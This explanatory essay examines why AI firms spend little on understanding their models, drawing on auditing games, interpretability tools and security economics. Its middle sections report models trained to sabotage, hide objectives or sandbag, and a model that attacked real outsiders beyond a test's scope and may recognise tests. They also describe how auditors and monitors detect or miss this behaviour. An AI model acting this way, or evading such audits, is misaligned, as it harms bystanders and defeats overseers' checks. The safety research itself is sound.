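# Why AI firms underinvest in understanding their own models, and which incentives could change it

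## What does it take for a firm to understand its own model?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI develop large language models, the AI systems that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. They can build and sell a model without understanding in any detail how it works inside. They can find out some of this, but the work takes money and scarce specialists, and it can delay a product that is otherwise ready. How much of this work to do is a business decision that depends on who gains from the knowledge and who bears the loss when a poorly understood model does damage.

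### Why the makers do not know

People write the instructions in a conventional program, so if a payroll program gets a pension wrong, a programmer can read through it and find the faulty line. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that together turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers choose the layout of the network and the text it learns from, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's predictions with real text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or other models rate highly. Training never records why a weight has the value it has.

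The developer therefore has a complete copy of the model but very little explanation of how it works. The developer can print every weight and record the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a sentence. But nobody can simply read off what those numbers mean, and Google DeepMind (2025) calls the models' internal decision-making "largely opaque". This makes it hard to find the exact reason when a model misbehaves.

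Model understanding here means what a developer knows about how and why its model behaves as it does. Testing the model's behaviour contributes least to this understanding. A tester gives the model tasks, scores the outputs, and learns what the model does only in the situations the tester thought of. Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and a model may act differently when a task looks like a test.

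Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It requires white-box access, meaning permission to inspect the weights and activations as well as to send inputs and read outputs. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that splits activations into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable topic. Specialists must then interpret the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that explains activations in sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Applied to a model in the middle of writing a couplet, the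 tool showed that the model had selected "rabbit" as the rhyme before reaching the end of the line. However, a description can score well while containing false statements, because the score measures only whether it carries enough information to recover the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a description that quoted phrases absent from the text the model was processing.

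A model audit is a structured investigation of a model, or of the developer's safety claims about it, by an internal team or an outsider. It starts from a question, such as whether the model pursues an aim its developer did not intend, and may use behavioural tests, interpretability or both.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Judging whether an audit works is hard because normally nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit and other people try to discover it without being told what it is.

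Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in March 2025. Their model aimed to exploit flaws in the scoring that guides training, which is called reward hacking, and they trained it further to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Access to the model matters in such games. In a later game, on models that deliberately underperform in tests, auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify the underperformers.

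Anthropic has since run a game to test its own release procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They instructed this model to sabotage the company's work, collected its responses, deleted the instruction, and trained a copy on what remained, so that the copy sabotaged work unprompted. They made three saboteurs using variants of this method and put them alongside two benign models.

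The auditor, Sam Bowman, has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and did not know which model was which. His behavioural evidence came from an automated agent, which had put the models through simulated situations using about 700 different starting instructions. The agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report. Bowman classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed and put the chance that the saboteurs were working against the company above 97 per cent.

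The automated agent alone would have caught one of the three saboteurs. Transcripts from the other two contained plain sabotage, sometimes with the intention stated in the model's written reasoning, and the agent had usually flagged those transcripts individually. But the benign models also behaved erratically, so the two saboteurs' average scores did not stand out, and the summary report omitted the sabotage. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The result is reassuring, but the case was fairly easy because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide anything from an audit.

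The auditor did much worse in the most comparable recent game on a concealed motive. The target, a variant of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips, all stemming from a single hidden motivation. To win, the auditor had to name that motivation. Earlier interpretability tools had succeeded by leading the auditor back to the training data that implanted it. Anthropic withheld that data this time, because a real model may have no such telltale data. The auditor won only 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

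Access to a model's internals does not always help an audit either. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, and gave an automated investigator ten guesses per run. Using ordinary chat, the investigator named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58 per cent without access to the internals. White-box tools, which do use the internals, raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models trained most thoroughly against confessing. This was partly because the investigator, a small model, often had the right evidence but drew no useful hypothesis from it. The result still matters to a firm deciding what to buy, because a tool can reveal something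 true about a model without improving the audit.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more flattering result, from an interpretability tool that ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. The tool compared text that showed the objective with text that did not, so the researchers already had examples of the behaviour they were looking for. In all these games, researchers also plant the behaviours with narrow extra training. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, it is unclear whether success at finding such behaviours carries over to ones that arise by themselves.

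### Knowing what happened and not why

A well-documented case of unplanted behaviour dates from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

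The investigators had a transcript showing what the model did, including its written reasoning, which described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. The obvious explanation is that the model made an honest mistake, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that explanation. The investigators recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the notes from which the model resumed its work, adding evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet after 16 additions, it still continued attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

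Järviniemi and colleagues propose that "motivated reasoning" explains that pattern, with the model's reasoning bending towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue. A simple mistake about the facts does not fit, since the bad arguments they catalogued all favoured the view that the target was simulated. Lack of ability does not explain the arguments either, because less capable Anthropic models produced fewer of them. The researchers suspect that the tendency came from training that favours finishing tasks, but they are much less sure of this. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training process, and much of it consists of the model's own statements, which they had no clear way to verify. Although they worked closely with Anthropic, which has the training information, their published explanation is still a hypothesis.

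This uncertainty matters in practice because a developer that does not know what caused a fault cannot easily tell whether it has removed it. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of samples. The figure was 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, another later Anthropic model. But the later models' reasoning also mentions far more often that the task may be a test of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), which Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned in only 2 per cent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models behave better or have become better at recognising the test.

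Behavioural tests can't easily separate those two explanations, since both predict good behaviour in a test, but interpretability might. In a test of whether a model takes destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found signs in the activations that the model represented the situation as a test in 16 per cent of cases, although this never appeared in its written reasoning. In ordinary use by customers who had agreed to share their data, the figure was below 1 per cent. Because the interpretability tool can produce false descriptions, these findings give investigators a lead but not proof.

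### What the work uses up

Google DeepMind has published unusually concrete figures on the resources needed to study a model. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a free set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* reports that producing the tools meant storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion weights. That is about 37 times as many weights as the largest Gemma 3 model has. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, storage alone (110 million gigabytes) would cost about $2.2 million a month. Google's own cost is probably lower.

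That outlay produced tools, which researchers still have to use to explain the model. The tools may also become outdated quickly. The same team says in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders.

Understanding a model takes skilled staff and time as well as computing. The natural language autoencoder paper has 20 authors, whose skills the same companies could use to build products. Running the method also takes a lot of computing, because it generates hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for every activation it explains. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Audits take place before release, when each week of delay is a week without sales, and they can end with an unwelcome recommendation. Bowman's verdict on the saboteurs, for example,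 was that he would "try hard to block broad deployment".

Studying a model also requires access to private records. Treutlein and colleagues could build realistic saboteurs because they had records of how Anthropic's own staff use Claude, which no outsider has. AISI and Anthropic had to agree on terms that let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts. Every such arrangement exposes something that a company or its customers would rather keep private, so choosing an outside auditor is delicate.

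### Some economics

Four terms from economics and law help show who bears these costs and who benefits. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. One fell on the maintainer in the July incident, who had no part in the arrangement between AISI and Anthropic. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who did not pay. A published interpretability method comes close, since competitors can use Anthropic's released code for free.

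The other two terms concern who pays after an accident. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so a court has to decide how much care was reasonable.

The economics of information security applies ideas like these to computer systems and goes back largely to Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that insecurity, which engineers tended to treat as a technical problem, is "at least as much due to perverse incentives". His opening example was cash machines. When a customer complained about a withdrawal and the bank disputed it, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, so the banks in those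 countries grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. In the software industry Anderson described, as in today's AI industry, buyers could not judge the quality of what they bought, the rewards went to whoever reached the market first, and much of the damage from a flaw fell on strangers. Governments have also had more than two decades to try remedies in cybersecurity, so there are results to examine. The comparison is weaker for repair. A programmer who understands a security flaw can usually find and change the faulty code, whereas the investigators of the July incident had a full record of what went wrong but no equivalent code to correct.

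## Do AI firms really invest too little in it?

A firm invests too little in understanding its models if spending one more dollar on the work would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm to society. Society includes the firm, its customers and people who have never used the product. Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Once the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, the firm should spend it on something else, even if it still knows little about its model.

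A small share of the budget does not prove that an AI company spends too little on safety, although critics usually complain about the share. Suppose, as a simplification, that a firm's models would cause expected harm of H₀ if it made no effort to understand them, and that spending x lowers the harm to H₀ / (1 + x/k), where k is the sum that would halve it. The next dollar then prevents (H₀/k) / (1 + x/k)² dollars of harm. Suppose also that the firm spends $50 million of its $10 billion total costs, or 0.5 per cent, on understanding, and that H₀ is $900 million. If $100 million would halve the harm, the next dollar prevents $4 of harm, and more spending is worthwhile until the total reaches $200 million. If halving the harm would take $900 million, the next dollar prevents only about 90 cents of harm, so the firm already spends too much.

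Answering the question therefore requires knowing how much firms spend and how much harm the next dollar would prevent. Companies publish little about their spending, and there is no good public estimate of the harm that more spending would prevent.

### Counting people, papers and chips

The best-known headcount of AI safety staff comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it "a rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of the column, gives the count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. The summary also notes that the count comes without a definition of a safety job, and that the number varies widely by firm, from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. As a measure of how many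 people work on understanding models, the figure could be too high or too low. It may include someone who writes usage policies and never studies how a model works, and it leaves out an engineer who spends only a day a week tracing odd behaviour.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke counted publications instead. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or other. He estimated that the safety share had risen over time at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic, which surprised him given Anthropic's reputation.

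Readers soon found problems with the count. Finke had left out a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work, which made the company's safety share look too low, and he agreed that he needed to add it. Google DeepMind's share looks low because it also publishes a lot of ordinary science. A more basic objection was that the companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so Finke was comparing safety work with a total that leaves out most of what they do. This makes every company's safety share look too high. Finke said the measurement was accurate but its connection to what he wanted to know was dubious.

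In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct figure, based on its use of computing power during one week in July. Safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research, and 12 per cent of the computing power used for research carried out by AI itself, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the figures exclude the computing power that runs safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses, and that safety research generally needs less computing power than training a leading model.

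The last point is a good reason not to treat 6 per cent as a measure of effort. Examining a model takes far fewer chips than making one, so a company could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still report that safety uses a small share of its computing power. But Anthropic picked the categories and did the counting. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, though they would still have to decide what counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capabilities activities in a way that companies could not evade by relabelling their work, and concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition.

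Company accounts are even less helpful. Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish detailed finances when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculated from those documents that computing for research and development made up 45 per cent of Minimax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half. For Anthropic, it used press reports, which imply 42 per cent for the whole of 2025. The other categories are computing to serve customers, staff, and everything else. Spending on safety work of any kind is included in these categories and not listed separately.

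Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, about 60 per cent of its computing costs went to research and development. If that proportion still held and the July week was typical, 6 per cent of the research and development spending would be roughly $360 million a quarter. Over a year, that would be more than three times what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2023. The sum hardly seems trivial, though only part of it goes to finding out how models work, and the harm that a misunderstood model could do has presumably grown too.

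### What the companies already do

Some of the effort is visible without financial accounts. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have interpretability teams. Anthropic has people audit its models before release, and its researchers have examined activations to see whether a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it disclosed six cases.

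Anthropic's legal form also lets its managers defend spending that earns nothing, though it does not specify how much they should spend. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, explains that as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI.

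Private investors have also put money into interpretability. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that Anthropic had joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire, a company whose software identifies the concepts a model has learned and lets users adjust them. The investors presumably expected a return, which is evidence that at least some of the field has value. But Anthropic alone spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development that year, more than 80 times the $50 million invested in Goodfire.

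The most expensive step may be Anthropic's recent delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had been delayed by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

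Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

Forecasters also doubt that these steps would delay dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, which models the path to very advanced AI, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's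 model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because research can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates cover how much later dangerous AI would arrive, not what Anthropic might learn or fix in the meantime. Six weeks that delayed dangerous AI by two days could still be worthwhile if Anthropic found one serious fault in that time. It is less clear how much of the time will go to understanding models, since better security for the weights does not help with that.

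### Perhaps the work does not pay

Even firms with good incentives would spend little on understanding their models if the work achieved little. In the simple model above, k would then be large, and pushing firms to spend more would waste money. One commenter on Finke's count took an extreme version of this view, arguing that the companies could close all their safety teams without losing anything useful for preventing human extinction.

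Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features, are the best-known disappointment. The splitting is necessary because each number in the activations usually helps to represent many unrelated things. The autoencoder is trained to use only a few features at once (hence "sparse"), and researchers hoped that those few would show what information the model was using.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published the results of testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers built from the autoencoder's features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar requests. As a result, the team cut back its basic research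 on sparse autoencoders.

The team did not give up on interpretability. Later in 2025 it set out what it called a pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that could work, and check their progress on a task with a measurable result. It also released the Gemma Scope 2 tools that December. It probably would have done neither if it thought the whole field was unproductive. The episode is good evidence that one expensive method brought low returns, but the team also found a cheap method that worked. However, a probe that flags a harmful request does not explain why the model would comply, so the success was more in monitoring than in understanding.

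Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, doubts that this kind of explanation should be central. He told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Many of the most effective protections, such as filtering a model's answers, work without anyone examining the model's internals. He also warns against what researchers call the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its inner workings. People judge most technologies by whether they perform reliably in real conditions.

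Anthropic's operations lend this some support. According to IT之家, an automated monitor checks the actions of AI agents working inside the company before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. Neither system has to explain why an agent tried something it should not have. If a company can stop most bad actions this way, a dollar spent on a better monitor may prevent more harm than a dollar spent on interpretability.

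But Kapoor's phrase does not settle whether the next dollar is worth spending. A smoke alarm is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a fire, but it is still worth buying. His standard of reliable performance in real conditions has also become harder to apply before a model is released. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A company that waits to see how such a model performs in real conditions is testing it on its customers and sometimes on other people.

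Amodei made the opposite case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers who cannot see a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. Looking inside might let them block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also thought that opacity kept AI out of financial and safety-critical work where a few mistakes could be very harmful. He considered the work urgent because he saw interpretability as being in a race with models' growing abilities. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

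If Amodei is right about the race, the results of today's research understate its value, because methods take years to mature and developers will need them by a certain date. However, his essay argues that the methods are needed, which does not show that they are achievable. With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic's best published result on a well-concealed motive is a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent. The more recent *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, and that progress in capabilities must now slow so that prevention can keep up. This could mean that competition stops firms from doing enough, or that money by itself no longer speeds up the safety work, which would explain why he asks for time.

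Many people inside the industry blame competition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know about that pressure, but their statement is about the speed of development, not how much a larger budget for understanding models would achieve.

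### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to plant both obvious and well-concealed behaviours in a set of models, then randomly assign auditing teams different amounts of time and computing power. If the better-funded teams found little more, the returns on extra spending would be low. If they found serious faults at a cost well below the likely harm, and companies still did not pay for audits of that size, poor incentives would better explain the low spending.

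In Anthropic's saboteur auditing game, an expert caught two saboteurs that the automated agent alone would have missed, with at most two hours of reading. That time would be very good value if a real saboteur were otherwise going to be released. White-box tools helped much less when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them with an automated investigator. Both games used planted behaviours, but they suggest that a firm could be spending too little on skilled people who read transcripts and too much on certain tools.

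AI firms can also be compared with organisations that have nothing to sell. If a government institute had the same access as a company and also concluded that deeper study was not worth its cost, commercial incentives could hardly be the reason. At present, outsiders rarely have that access. The researchers who investigated the July incident lacked information about how Mythos 5 had been trained, so they may have struggled to explain its behaviour as much because of missing records as because of weak methods.

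Better spending data would help too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Anthropic considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Several years of such figures would show whether spending on safety jumps when a new law or a large customer demands it. A jump would mean that weak incentives had been holding spending down, though whether the extra spending was worthwhile would depend on what the work uncovered.

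OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a policy that would test both explanations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a set of common capability limits, which each company would adopt and would not cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A company would then have a strong commercial reason to pay for this work, because it could not build its next model without first learning more about the current one. If companies soon reached milestones that an outsider had set and checked, weak incentives would look like the reason for their earlier slow progress. If they spent heavily and still fell short, the difficulty of the science would be the more likely reason.

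## Why does a firm's own interest stop short of what society needs?

A firm can weigh its costs and benefits correctly, do all the research that pays, and still study its models far less than society would want. This is because it compares the cost of the research with the losses it expects to bear itself, and ignores losses that fall on others.

Computer security has many examples of harm that falls on people other than those who could prevent it. Anderson observed that people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, describes electricity companies that connected their control systems to the internet because this made them cheaper to run. A long blackout would cost the public far more than it would cost the company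 in lost revenue, so he expects such companies to spend too little on preventing one. For AI, Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim but not the developer. They add that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

### How large the gap can be

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much a firm should spend on protecting information such as a customer list. The firm starts with an expected loss, L, and each extra dollar it spends reduces that loss by less than the one before.

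In one of the two families of formulas they studied, spending z cuts the expected loss from L to L / (αz + 1)^β, where larger values of α and β mean that spending works better. The firm wants the lowest possible sum of spending and remaining loss, z + L / (αz + 1)^β. Calculus gives the answer:

z* = [(αβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

When β = 1, this simplifies to (√(αL) − 1) / α. This is the formula used earlier to judge whether a safety budget is too small, with α in place of 1/k.

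Suppose that β is 1 and α is 0.1 per $1 million, so that the first $10 million of spending halves the expected loss. Suppose also that a developer's model would cause $1 billion of expected harm if nobody studied it, of which the developer would bear $100 million and other people $900 million. For the developer, αL is 10, so it spends (√10 − 1) / 0.1, or about $21.6 million. For society, αL is 100, and the best total spending is $90 million.

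| Spending ($ million) | Developer's remaining loss | Other people's remaining loss | Spending plus all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 21.6 | 31.6 | 284.6 | 337.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 190 |

If the developer spent $90 million, it would reduce its own loss by $90 million and be no better off than if it had spent nothing. It stops at $21.6 million, where the next dollar would save it one dollar and save everyone else nine. This one-to-nine ratio depends only on how the harm is divided, because the formula assumes that spending reduces everyone's losses in the same proportion. How much more the developer ought to spend also depends on α and β.

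The gap would be wider if the developer bore only $10 million of the $1 billion. It would then spend nothing, although the best total to spend would still be $90 million. A company may be near that position when a possible disaster would cost more than it owns, since it cannot pay more than that.

These figures only illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has measured α for interpretability or the share of the harm that developers would bear.

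The formula also assumes that even a small amount of spending helps, but interpretability may require a large outlay before it yields anything, as Gemma Scope 2 did. In the example, the developer can gain at most $46.8 million from the work. If setting it up cost more than that, the developer would do none of it, even though society would gain up to $810 million before set-up costs.

Security managers often quote the Gordon-Loeb model's result that the best amount to spend on security is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the original expected loss. This limit holds for both families of formulas in the model, and the best amount is usually much less. With β = 1, the maximum is 25 per cent. These percentages are shares of the expected loss, not of the company's budget.

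Gordon and Loeb left open whether their 37 per cent limit held for every reasonable formula. In 2006 Jan Willemson showed that it does not, using an example that met their conditions but in which the best spending reached 50 per cent of the loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, the figure rose close to 100 per cent. A developer therefore cannot defend a small budget by citing the 37 per cent rule unless it can show that its spending works in the way the rule requires.

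In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors extended the model to include harm to outsiders. They found that, for the kinds of formula used in the original model, counting this harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected outside loss. In the example, that limit is about $333 million, and the actual increase is $68.4 million. The extension confirms that private firms can underinvest by a large amount, but only up to that limit.

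Gordon and Loeb's model is an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. It excludes catastrophic losses because it assumes that the firm cares only about the average loss. Such a firm would be indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion, which is unrealistic if the larger loss would destroy the firm. The model also assumes that spending directly provides protection, but money spent on understanding an AI system protects people only if the developer acts on what it learns, perhaps by retraining the system or delaying its release.

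### Work that every firm can use

Harm to outsiders is one reason for low spending. Another is that AI firms can use one another's research. The economist Hal Varian distinguishes three cases of shared protection in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In the total-effort case, protection depends on everyone's combined effort, like the strength of a city wall that many people build. In the weakest-link case, it depends on whoever does least, because attackers come over the lowest part of the wall. In the best-effort case, which Varian calls "best shot", it depends on whoever does most, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

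Published interpretability methods are partly a case of total effort, because many teams add to general knowledge of how models work, and partly a case of best effort, because when several tools do the same job, everyone can use the best one. In both cases, Varian predicts that the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs will do all the work.

Suppose that ten identical developers each expect to lose $100 million, and that published methods would reduce all their losses along the same Gordon-Loeb curve as before. Each developer would be willing to pay only until their total spending reached $21.6 million, so the ten would spend at most that much. The best total for the group would be $90 million. Adding more developers would raise the best total without raising actual spending. This shortfall arises even if nobody outside the industry is harmed.

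Anthropic and Google DeepMind both pay for interpretability research and publish some of it, so the prediction that only one firm would pay is too strong. One likely reason both pay is that doing the research gives a firm experienced staff and early access to the results, which reading about it does not. Other developers can still save money by waiting for these two to publish.

Checks on a firm's own model are different, because one developer's audit cannot reveal what is wrong with another's model. If a serious accident at any one company would hurt the whole industry or the whole public, everyone's protection depends on the least careful firm. Varian finds that in this weakest-link case, identical firms need not do less than would be best for them jointly. Each firm is willing to match the others' effort, because doing less would reduce protection for everyone, including itself. However,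 the firms can also remain at a low level of effort, since none gains by being more careful than the rest.

AI developers differ widely, as Olson's rough count of their safety staff suggests. When firms differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how safe everyone is, and a more careful firm cannot make up for it. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will do very little. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, advise software companies to hire more testers, because their efforts add up, and fewer but better programmers, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw. The equivalent for AI would be to let a few strong teams develop the methods but make sure that every developer applies them.

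Some harms don't fit the weakest-link case. If one company's model gives a customer bad medical advice, a rival's careful audit makes no difference. The division of losses in the Gordon-Loeb example is a better guide to such harms.

### When one firm builds the model and others sell it

Many people use AI through a product made by a company that did not develop the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation, while the provider loses nothing directly. Decisions come in this order:

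1. The provider chooses how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its fee, taking the other agencies' deals as given.
3. Each agency chooses how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

The provider's spending helps every agency, but less efficiently than training designed for travel questions. If the provider collects n units of safety data and an agency adds k of its own, the agency benefits as if it had k + n^ρ units, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Accident costs then fall along a curve that, as Tsoy notes, is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's.

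The provider gains from safety only through the fees. A safer model makes access more valuable to an agency, and the provider and agency bargain over how to split that gain. If they have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider gets half the gain but pays the whole cost of the improvement. With ρ also set at one half, the provider's safety level in Tsoy's formulas is a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit, provided the agencies are also investing. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone.

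In this situation the finished products are no less safe, because each agency has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves out. But it is wasteful for many agencies to pay for work that the provider could have done once. Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs and gives it an advantage over rivals.

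Agencies would find it much harder to make up for missing knowledge of how the model works. They can train the model on examples from their own customers, but they usually have no access to the internals of a leading company's model. If the provider does not investigate why the model behaves as it does, probably nobody else can. Tsoy's result may therefore be more worrying for model understanding than for the kinds of safety training it describes.

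Tsoy's analysis covers routine errors such as offensive answers and unqualified advice. It assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use and become predictably rarer as developers add training data. Developers have no such data for a catastrophe that has never happened. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also omits the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the provider can fall short even by that measure.

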